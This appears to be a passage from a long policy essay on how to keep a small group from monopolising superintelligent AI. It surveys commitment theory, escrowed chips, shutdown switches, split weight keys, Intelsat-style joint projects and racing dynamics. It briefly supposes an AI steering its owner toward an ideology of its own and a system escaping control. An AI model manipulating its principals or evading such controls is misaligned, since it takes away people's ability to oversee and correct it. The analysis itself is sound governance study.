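Another commenter doubted that comfort would make anyone wiser. People often start the hard work of improving themselves when something feels wrong and distraction no longer helps, but a superintelligent AI could supply endless distraction. The commenter saw little reason to expect that a three-year-old who got whatever they asked for, and never faced a difficulty they hadn't asked for, would grow into a good adult.

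The same commenter described Herd's view as a bet on a small daily chance, ε, that the ruler will make the request that starts them improving. After *n* days, the probability that they have made it is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

which approaches certainty if they live long enough. If ε were one in 10,000, it would reach 84% after 50 years. But on any day the ruler might instead make some other request, perhaps to alter their own mind, that ends their interest in improving. If the daily chance of that is δ, the good request comes first with a probability of about ε/(ε + δ), however long the ruler lives. With δ at three times ε, this is 25%. A voluntary handover has the same structure. The five would have to choose it only once and would have a very long time in which to do so, but they could also close off the choice.

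Slepnev objects that, historically, subjects have usually fared worse when power over them was more absolute. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with powerful AI would not need to exploit anyone for it. Slepnev answers that being useless to the powerful has not protected people either, citing Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. Herd explains their treatment by saying that settlers wanted their land. Both accounts fit the cases, and neither man has an example of a ruler who was truly secure.

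Wealth and safety would not end rivalry over status. A commenter noted that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this, but expects such worries to be far milder than the fear that a rival will torture one's family. He also accepts that contests for power favour bad people and make them worse. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, and that such people are more common among the powerful. His optimism therefore depends on both who wins and how winning changes them.

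Finally, the AI advising the ruler may not be neutral. A commenter suggested that an AI could lead its owner towards Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology of its own making, and that the owner might find any of them fulfilling. Slepnev expects rulers to reject an AI that second-guesses them and to demand one that agrees. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember having asked. But the five control their model's training and specification, so they can decide how hard it argues for a handover before they ask its opinion.

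### What psychologists have found about power

Laboratory studies give some support to both sides. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies of power and aggression, two of which used people's power at work. People with power became more aggressive when they felt incompetent in their role, but the effect disappeared when the researchers boosted their sense of self-worth. *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which most leaders acted in their group's interest. However, leaders with a strong desire to dominate withheld information from the group and excluded a skilled member when their own position was unstable. Both results fit Herd's claim that insecurity makes powerful people behave worse.

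In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers, and varied how many followers and how much discretion each leader had. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more discretion more often made choices that paid them more but shrank the group's total. In a second study, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

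The experiments involved brief tasks or modest sums, and researchers could end the session at any time, so nobody held power for decades or without limit. Unlike the Argentine experiment, they measured how people used power rather than whether they gave it up.

### What a sincere statement tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain executive would give up control. An executive who would do so is very likely to have said so in public, say 95%. But one who would keep control also has reasons to say it, since it reassures regulators and attracts staff, so the outsider puts that chance at 80%. After hearing the statement, the outsider should raise the estimate to

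(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

or from 30% to 34%. The numbers are invented, but the small change is typical of statements that cost little to make.

The statement would count for more if the outsider knew that the executive was sincere. But the executive would still have formed the intention before having anything to give up, and by the time the choice arrives, someone else may be in charge, or the same person may want something different. A sincere executive could also hold the view that Altman gave his staff, that no company should dominate but OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime.

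An outsider would learn more from a specific commitment that required a real sacrifice. If 60% of willing executives would sign a binding agreement that named a recipient and a trigger, and only 10% of unwilling ones would, a signature would raise the estimated chance that an executive is willing from 30% to 72%. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, accepting a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. The pause is evidence of restraint, but not of willingness to share control.

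Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Their response to proposed regulation is a better test of their intentions, because it can require them to give something up now. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* praises Altman's call to work within the democratic process, but points out that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. An executive can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but if an executive opposed every binding rule while promising to share power later, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the promise.

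## The case for binding a developer before it is powerful

Outsiders who can't tell whether an executive is sincere could try to make sincerity matter less. Some people therefore want developers to agree in advance to terms for giving up control, while they still need employees, investors, chip makers and governments, any of whom can ask for something in return.

Most of the theory behind this view comes from research on how rulers and states bind themselves. It applies to an AI company only where the company depends on other people as a new ruler does.

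### Why leaders might let their supporters depose them

An aspiring ruler needs captains who will fight, and the captains expect a reward after the victory. But once the ruler is secure, paying them brings little immediate benefit. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) works out what kind of ruler could still recruit captains.

In the model, the ruler of an island receives an income every year. Challengers turn up at random, and the ruler has to defeat each one to stay in power. If the ruler has *n* captains and the challenger has *m*, the ruler wins with probability

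*n*ˢ/(*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ)

where *s* determines how much larger numbers help. Fighting costs a captain *c*. If challengers arrive at an average rate of λ a year and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ, a captain will fight only for a yearly income of at least

*c*(δ + λ)/*p*

where *p* is the ruler's chance of winning.

Myerson gives an example in which the island yields 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average (λ = 0.2), δ is 0.05 and fighting costs 5. Both sides have 30 captains, so the odds are even and each captain needs 5 × 0.25/0.5 = 2.5 a year. Paying all 30 costs 75 a year and leaves the ruler 15. Receiving that 15 a year for as long as the reign lasts is worth 100 to the ruler. If the ruler stops paying, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger arrives and then loses for lack of an army, but this is worth 360. So the ruler would cheat, and captains who foresee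 this won't join.

Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at court, find out when the ruler cheats any of them, and can then remove the ruler at once. Cheating is now worth nothing to the ruler and paying is still worth 100, so the captains can believe the promise. Myerson calls this a strong court. In a weak court, the captains also share their grievances, but they can only stay at home when the next challenger comes, which still leaves the ruler with the 360. A leader in this example can therefore raise an army only by giving the captains the power to remove the ruler.

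An AI company also recruits people with promises about a future in which it may not need them. Engineers who can only resign resemble a weak court, because a chief executive close to powerful AI might be able to do without them. Engineers, investors and suppliers would resemble a strong court if together they could dismiss the chief executive or shut down the data centres. They would also have to find out about a broken promise in time, which is hard in a company that keeps its teams apart for security.

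Supporters mainly enforce promises made to them, though. Myerson points out that a ruler may be able to cheat people the court regards as alien without losing anyone's support. Staff and investors might likewise defend their own shares and say nothing when the company drops a promise to the public. A court can enforce a wider obligation if breaking it would look to the supporters like cheating one of them. Myerson thinks this is most natural when the leader has professed the obligation all along while winning them over. A company that attracts researchers by promising to share control may therefore find that promise harder to break than one that attracts them with pay.

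A small group may also want to stay small. If the supporters share the island's income equally, each newcomer takes a full share, so in Myerson's example they settle on 18 members instead of 30. Five people who controlled an AI as equals would have the same reason to keep others out.

Supporters have less power over a ruler who feels safe. With a weak court, the share of income that a ruler can credibly promise to supporters is at most *p*λ/(δ + λ). At even odds, this is at most 40% when a challenger appears every five years, but only about 8% when one appears every century. A developer with a decisive lead would expect no challengers, so its leaders would have to fear only people who could still remove them directly. Myerson argues that tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin could turn on their courtiers because their early supporters had misjudged them. The early supporters of an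 AI company could make the same mistake.

### Why constraints on paper often fail

Meng (2019) reports in *Accessing the state* that from 1946 to 2008, authoritarian regimes had a constitution 93% of the time, a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time. Yet 44% of leadership changes in those years were not peaceful, and 61% of the ruling parties in power between 1946 and 2010 did not outlast their founding leader. Meng argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other people real power, for example as vice president or defence minister. Someone in such a post gains money, prestige and followers, and becomes an obvious replacement if the leader breaks a promise.

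In Meng's model, a leader and a group of insiders divide a sum of 1 in each of two periods. If the insiders reject the leader's offer, the two sides fight, which destroys part of the sum. The leader can also give the insiders government posts at the start, which improves their chance of winning a fight in the second period. In an earlier draft, Meng lets the leader choose how much power to hand over, and its formulas give a worked example.

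Suppose that 90% of the money survives a fight, and that the insiders have an 85% chance of winning now but would have only a 45% chance, on average, in the next period. Fighting now would bring them 0.9 × 2 × 0.85 = 1.53 over the two periods. The leader can offer them at most 1 now. Next period the leader will offer only what they could win by fighting then, which averages 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The total of 1.405 is less than they expect from fighting now, so they rebel. Promising them more for the next period would not help, because by then the leader would probably be strong enough to break the promise. But if the leader gives them posts that raise their average chance next period to about 59%, accepting also brings them 1.53, and they stay loyal. The leader can then expect to keep 0.47, compared with 0.27 from a fight.

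If the leader were stronger and the insiders' present chance were 70%, the leader could satisfy them with about 0.86 now, without giving them any posts. So leaders accept constraints when they start out weak, even if they expect to be strong later.

Meng illustrates this with two founding presidents. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon was unpopular but favoured by the French colonial authorities when he took office in 1960, and he gave out powerful cabinet posts to win support. He made Paul Biya prime minister and constitutional successor in 1975, and Biya became president when Ahidjo retired in 1982. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a national hero with no serious rival. He left key posts vacant, including vice president and defence minister, and ruled until he died in 1993. Biya was still president when Meng wrote, so the arrangement in Cameroon transferred power within a ruling group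 rather than to the public.

Two cases are weak evidence, but Meng's later book found a similar pattern in 46 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, according to a review by Wescott (2021), *Constraining Dictatorship*. Regimes with succession rules and shared key posts lasted longer, had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. Leaders usually adopted the succession rules within a year of taking office, and they or their successors rarely revoked them. Term limits mattered much less because they don't name a successor. An AI company's promise to give up control "eventually" is like a term limit. It would be more like a succession rule if the company named the recipient and gave it some power beforehand.

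A company could do the equivalent of giving up a ministry by letting other people hold something it needs, such as a large share of its chips, the permits for its data centres, or part of the authorisation required to retrain its AI model. On Meng's account, a company would give these up while it was short of money and computers, but refuse once it had plenty. It would also give up no more than it had to, since leaders in Meng's model never bind themselves completely.

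The comparison is weakest in the second period, when Meng's model assumes that the insiders' posts still give them power, as they usually would in a government. But someone who holds a third of a company's chips has power over it only until the company can replace them. Meng suggests that future work should examine how leaders remove rules that bind them, which may be the most important question for powerful AI.

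### Four ways to make a promise costly

Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which a promise has to hold after whoever made it has become powerful. They examine a promise of restraint that the US government might make to rival states. They focus on the government because it might buy powerful AI from companies or become closely tied to them, and because foreign governments may regard the companies as an arm of the state anyway. Their reasoning also applies to a company's promise to everyone outside it, who must decide whether to stop the company while they can.

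A costly signal is an action that may earn trust because it requires a sacrifice. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies the costs of such signals by when the signaller incurs them and whether their size depends on what the signaller does later.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
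| Sunk costs | At once | No | It pauses training for several months |
| Installment costs | Later | No | It funds an outside inspectorate every year |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | It deposits money that it loses if it breaks the promise |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes | It makes a public pledge and loses its reputation if it breaks it |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same scheme to AI in 2023. It counted public commitments to test models as tying hands, and tools that account for chip use in data centres as an installment cost.

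Sunk costs are the least effective way to make a promise credible in Patell and Guest's analysis. Suppose that a company would lose 20 if outsiders stopped it, and that breaking its promise later would gain it 1,000. A company that intends to break the promise would pay up to 1,020 now to be left alone, while one that intends to keep it would pay only up to 20. Any price high enough to deter the insincere company would also deter the sincere one. A training pause is a sunk cost of this kind. It might make a company's models safer, but a company that meant to keep control for good would have at least as strong a reason to pause as one that meant to share it.

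Installment costs fail in the same way, because the company pays them whether or not it keeps its promise. They are even weaker if the company can stop paying once it is powerful.

Experiments also suggest that people who send costly signals overrate them. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, Quek (2016) found that participants with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down less often than these participants expected. In the later experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. Quek's examples are mostly about threats, such as a country's resolve to defend an ally, so they are indirect evidence about promises to hold back.

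Tying hands differs from sunk costs because the penalty falls only on someone who breaks the promise. If the penalty is larger than the gain, even an insincere company will keep its promise, so the penalty doesn't have to reveal who is sincere. Patell and Guest doubt that a loss of reputation would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries can punish a state only if it still needs to deal with them. A company's promise is stronger in the first respect, since the voters, customers and employees who heard it would be the victims if the company broke it. But they too can punish the company only while it needs them. Even after that, its leaders would lose something by breaking the promise, because they would rule as tyrants when people might have admired them.

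Legal duties can add to the consequences of breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. They warn that such a law would be hard to draft, and cite a 2014 bill that covered combat operations lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces. The bill might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A company's pledge could fail in the same way if it covered only models above a certain size and the company got the same results from many smaller ones.

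### How power and people change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect every kind of costly signal. One, the *power shift problem*, is that a penalty has to deter the developer after it has powerful AI, when it has much more to gain and much less to fear. A fine that would ruin the company today might be trivial after a few years of AI-driven growth. The company's past behaviour also becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, because it behaved well when investors and governments could punish it.

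The *type shift problem* is that the people in charge may change, or may come to want something different. A chief executive who makes a sincere promise can retire, be forced out or grow fond of power. Nobody has held this much power before, so outsiders have little evidence of how people behave with it and may assume the worst.

Patell and Guest put a limit on how much of this risk outsiders would accept. Suppose that a penalty is enough to restrain the present leaders, but there is a probability *p* that more aggressive people, whom it would not restrain, will be in charge when the time comes. If stopping the company now would cost outsiders *c*, and a broken promise would cost them *V*, they should leave it alone only if

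*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If *c* is 20 and *V* is 1,000, they can accept at most a 2% chance of such a change. A company could meet this objection with a penalty that would deter anyone who might plausibly take over, but that penalty would have to be even larger.

### What a bond would have to cost

The simplest reducible cost is a bond. The company deposits a sum with someone independent, gets it back if it keeps its promise and otherwise forfeits it. If *q* is the probability that a breach leads to forfeiture, a bond of *B* deters a company that would gain *G* only if

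*qB* > *G*

Suppose breaking the promise would gain the company 10 today. A bond of 50 with a 90% chance of forfeiture means an expected loss of 45, so the company keeps its word. With powerful AI, the gain might be 1,000, and the bond would have to exceed 1,000/0.9, or about 1,111. If the company could also use its AI to seize the bond back, reducing the chance of forfeiture to 10%, the bond would have to exceed 10,000, which is 200 times the original.

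These numbers are invented, but they show that the power shift weakens deterrence both by raising the gain and by lowering the chance of punishment. The company also has to post the bond before it has the AI. If everything it owns is then worth 500, it can't afford a bond large enough to deter it later. If a new chief executive valued the gain at 3,000, the bond would have to exceed 3,333 even with a 90% chance of forfeiture.

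Patell and Guest suggest two partial remedies. The deposit could grow with the economy, or it could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A growing deposit works only while the developer keeps paying in, and someone who could dominate a country seems unlikely to hold back to recover artefacts.

### Chips held abroad

In *escrow*, an independent party holds assets for others. Patell and Guest's most practical version uses AI chips. The United States would house many of them in a country it had little control over, and would use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

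Using chips kept abroad as the deposit would partly solve the problem of when to return it, because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still use them. If it instead deposited money and got it back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Another possibility is to return the deposit a set time after the AI reaches some level of ability, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

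Chips also have an advantage over money in the bond example. As AI does more of the world's work, the chips that run it become more valuable, so the deposit grows along with the temptation to break the promise. Losing the chips would also directly reduce the power of whoever controls the AI. If 60% of the chips that run the five's model were abroad, the host could cut the number of running copies by 60%.

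Patell and Guest raise two further objections to escrow. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be, since an amount that would deter an aggressive government is probably more than any government would agree to hand over. An aggressor with powerful AI might also take the deposit back by force. As a partial answer, they suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else. The aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking just one.

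A company that placed most of its chips with outside hosts could still build new ones elsewhere once its AI could help with the work, so somebody would have to watch for new data centres. Each host would also have to promise credibly not to abuse its position. It could threaten to switch off the chips whenever it wanted a concession, and it might try to copy the model's weights if they were stored in its territory. Spreading the chips over several hosts would limit what any one of them could demand, but each would also have fewer chips to withhold from the company.

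### Automatic penalties

A host might hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips, or might give in to threats. Patell and Guest therefore also consider *automatic degradation*, in which a breach triggers the penalty without anyone having to decide. Their example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect that the United States has struck first. For a company, the trigger might be an attempt to retrain its model without outside approval.

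The nuclear deal with Iran had a similar provision. Under a 2015 UN Security Council resolution, any party to the deal could report that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because sanctions returned by default, a divided Council could not prevent them by failing to act.

Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty for AI should leave room for such a vote. A state with overwhelming power may find a way to force anyone who can cancel the penalty to do so, but if nobody can cancel it, a false alarm could be disastrous. An adversary might also fake the evidence of a first strike in order to disable American systems, and the harsher the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that the evidence couldn't be faked. For the same reason, a company would be reluctant to let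 a faulty sensor or a malicious employee shut down its business.

The developer could also build new AIs without such a switch. This would take time and money, and the system could treat the attempt as a breach if outsiders or their sensors could detect it. Patell and Guest describe all these mechanisms as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to them today.

### Removing the option

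The bond, the chips and the switch all leave the developer free to break its promise and accept the loss. A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that makes breaking the promise impossible or very hard. If outsiders were certain that such a guarantee would work, they would not have to care how much the developer could gain by breaking its promise or who ran the developer.

The guarantee could cover an AI's abilities or its willingness to use them. A developer could remove the abilities most useful for seizing power, or make the AI refuse to use them even when its operators ask. Patell and Guest discuss weapons with similar limits, including some that fire only in response to an attack and others that stop working outside a certain area. The second kind only needs to detect its location, which is much easier than determining whether an attack has really taken place.

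Broader guarantees face serious problems. Developers cannot yet make a model's refusals fully reliable. Outsiders would have to check every highly capable model they knew about and satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent something for industry that people could use as a weapon without its help. Because AI systems help build their successors, each would also have to refuse to work on a new model that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that these refusals could make a badly chosen rule permanent.

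A company could also bind itself by never owning enough chips to run its model at full scale. If other parties with their own interests owned the rest, the company could not use the model's full strength alone. This resembles the real transfer of power that Meng thinks a constraint requires. The constraint would last only as long as the company could not get chips elsewhere.

### How much reassurance is enough

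Patell and Guest expect real rivals to be unsure what the United States could do and would want to do, and conclude that several imperfect measures together might reassure them. Rivals without such doubts would be much harder to convince, and convincing them might take technical breakthroughs.

Under the earlier condition, outsiders need less confidence in a developer's promise if they doubt that it will gain a decisive lead. If they would lose 1,000 from a broken promise and 20 from stopping the developer now, they can accept at most a 2% chance that it gains such a lead and then breaks its promise. If they are certain that it will gain the lead, they need to be at least 98% sure that it would keep its promise. If they think it has only a 10% chance of gaining the lead, they need to be only 80% sure, because 10% of the remaining 20% is 2%.

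This standard suits a rival state deciding whether to start a war. It is too low for a public that wants a share of control, because a developer that harmed nobody could satisfy it and still keep the AI. Even as a standard for preventing harm, it becomes harder to meet as the uncertainty clears up. If the chance of a decisive lead rose from 10% to 50%, outsiders would have to be 96% sure of the promise. By then they would probably have less power to demand anything that could make them that sure.

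## The case against any single developer holding control

A developer that promises to hand back power would have to keep that promise when it is strongest. Some people conclude that even a well-designed promise comes too late, and that nobody should become the sole holder of a powerful AI. They disagree about whether to prevent this by having many countries or investors own the leading project together, by letting many developers and users have powerful AI at the same time, or by having governments stop everyone from building it.

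### How the United States shared its satellites

Joint ownership has a precedent in Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill propose the organisation as a model for AI.

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before anyone had signed an international agreement. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the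 moon landing.

Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the inventions and technical data.

A member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. If a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

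The United States had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later in order to get these favourable ones quickly. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT. They added an assembly in which each country had one vote, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, when it faced competition from fibre-optic cables and the end of the Cold War had reduced its value to the United States.

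A leading power shared control of a technology it could have built alone, and later gave up its majority as agreed. But its reasons for sharing may not apply to AI. It wanted to win over developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have defeated that purpose. It also needed other countries to permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. And it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. A developer with powerful AI might need much less cooperation.

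The United States also expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it lost little by trading later influence for early control. If a developer expects its lead to grow, it would lose far more by making the same trade. Hadshar recognises this difference but notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. That gives the allies leverage until the United States has enough chips or can make its own.

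### A joint project for AI

MacAskill has since worked out a design based on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects most of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important in making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

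The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI. It would own the resulting models and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would train their most advanced models for AI research only through the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would also check that the model could not automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that followed these rules would get a share of the profits, cheap but limited access to the models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

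The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy non-voting shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what its specification must contain, such as a ban on loyalty to any one person or country.

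Together the founders would own 67%, just over two-thirds. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could also make major decisions alone. MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to consent, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. His draft treaty omits that requirement.

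Votes would not help the other founders if the United States took over the data centres. MacAskill would therefore put half the project's compute outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But a host that disabled the switches and obtained a readable copy of the weights would still have half the project's chips, which might be enough to dominate the others.

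Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members could expect to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated, but the smaller members of an AI project might be in a much weaker position if the United States had by then found a way to use the AI without them.

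### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a smaller change. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies would go on developing AI under government regulation, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a new international body because it relies on existing companies and property law. He takes no position on whether there should be one leading company or several.

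He also argues that it would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly better but still extremely unequal.

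Owning shares gives people control only if the shares carry enough votes. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while class C shares might go to the founders and other key parties. Suppose that a company has a million shares, of which 1,000 are class C and the rest class A. The class C shares make up 0.1% of the company but carry 1,000,000 votes, against 999,000 for all the others, so a few people who held them could together outvote the rest of the world. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

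The host government could still forbid products, halt development or seize the company, no matter who has the most votes. Bostrom wants the government to give up the option of seizure. Among other safeguards, he suggests treaties, data centres abroad, and a system that would let two-thirds of a group of countries shut down the company's data centres if the host broke its word. He also expects politicians and wealthy people who own shares to oppose a seizure. But these protections would equally help company leaders who were abusing their AI to resist a government trying to stop them.

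The votes in these arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Votes | What that party could do alone | What the others could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964 | United States: 60.1% at first | Make ordinary decisions and block any decision | Block important decisions |
| Intelsat from 1973 | United States: at most 40% | Pass nothing | Use at least 60% of the votes, if they agreed |
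| MacAskill's project | United States: 52% | Make ordinary decisions and block any decision | Block major decisions |
| Bostrom's model, equal votes per share | Any one foreign country: perhaps 20% at most | Pass nothing | Outvote it |
| Bostrom's model, special shares for founders | Founders: possibly a majority | Make any decision that shareholders vote on | Nothing, without the founders' support |

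Even a fair distribution of votes might matter little if AI improved very quickly, because shareholders who vote once a year can't supervise a model that changes every week. Bostrom concedes that much would then depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions.

The main objection to a joint project is that it has to be a monopoly, because otherwise an outsider could build an equally powerful AI and become its sole holder. Suppressing rivals would put all of the most powerful AI in one place, and anyone who captured it would face no competitor. MacAskill lists this concentration of power among his main doubts about the idea. States would also have to agree to the project first, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an AI monopoly faces some of the same obstacles as the old plans for international control of atomic energy.

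### Several developers and wide public use

Wide access avoids these problems by having no central project, so nobody has to trust a developer's promise to hand over sole control. If several companies have models of similar strength, none can easily impose its will or decide alone how AI affects the world, and a government can use one company's AI to check on another's. Customers who dislike one company's rules can go elsewhere. Bostrom adds that competition tends to speed up progress and pass more of the benefits to users.

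Three American companies are now near the front of AI development. Competition protects people only while the competitors stay close, and a gap that looks small today could become very large. Suppose the quality of the best models, on some measure, doubles every year. A company six months behind then has a model about 70% as good as the leader's. If automated research made quality double every month, a company six months behind would have a model only 1/64 as good. To preserve competition, the leader might then have to slow down or share its methods, and it would have little commercial reason to do either.

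Letting the public use a model offers weaker protection than competition does, because the company still controls the model. People would be more independent if they had their own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, but then nobody could easily stop them from removing the model's safeguards.

The most serious objection to wide access is that people could use their copies of the AI to attack others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, make attack much cheaper than defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be able to use AI against computer systems before anyone has used it to repair them all. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both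 catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people have an unrestricted copy of the AI. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The annual risk is one in 200,000 with five such people and about 63% with a million. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody else's AI can prevent the attack. Supporters of wide access would dispute that assumption. If defence is as easy as attack, more copies could make everyone safer. But if that turns out to be wrong, a release of weights is very hard to reverse.

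A copy could also help its owner build a better AI. One owner might then pull ahead of all the others and become the sole holder of control, which wide access was supposed to prevent. Developers can reduce both dangers by offering the public only versions with safeguards, but public access then does less to spread control.

Competition creates a further problem even if nobody outside the companies has a copy of the AI. Bostrom notes that if one company refuses to sell something harmful, another may sell it instead. A leader with rivals close behind also has less time to stop and make its AI safe. He therefore thinks the choice between one company and several depends on whether AI is like earlier technologies or carries extraordinary risks.

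### The argument that racing defeats itself

People who favour prohibition reject both a joint project and open competition, at least for now. They would prevent sole control by stopping anyone from building powerful AI. Critics usually reply that a country that stops development will lose to one that continues.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer this by accepting the assumptions behind the race, which are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. A state that saw its rival about to win would have good reason to attack the rival's data centres, with computer sabotage or missiles, while an attack could still work. If the leading state finished anyway, it might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If it kept control, the system would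 give whoever directed it enormous power at home. They think such power would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances in the United States.

Some researchers conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

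An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 4, a safe victory at 6 and a disaster at 0, and has an 80% chance of escaping each of the three dangers. Racing while its rival holds back is then worth

0.8³ × 6 ≈ 3.1

which is less than 4, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back. If the chance of escaping each danger were 90%, racing would be worth about 4.4, and the state would race even if it was sure that its rival would not. The argument therefore needs the dangers to be large. It may also convince only people who already believe that they are.

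In the 80% case, whether a state should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival. If both sides racing is worth 1.5 to each, and being left behind is worth 0, a state should hold back only if it is at least 62% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could give states this confidence, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. It is now doubtful that the two would be easy to distinguish, since the companies that sell AI for ordinary office work are also trying to build superintelligence.

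The calculation is also different for the five people in the imagined company, because they may want the concentrated power at home that endangers their country. If that danger is left out, racing alone is worth 0.8² × 6 = 3.84, almost as much as restraint, and even a slight desire for power would make up the difference. So an argument that persuades a government might not persuade the people running its leading AI project.

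### A treaty and a bill

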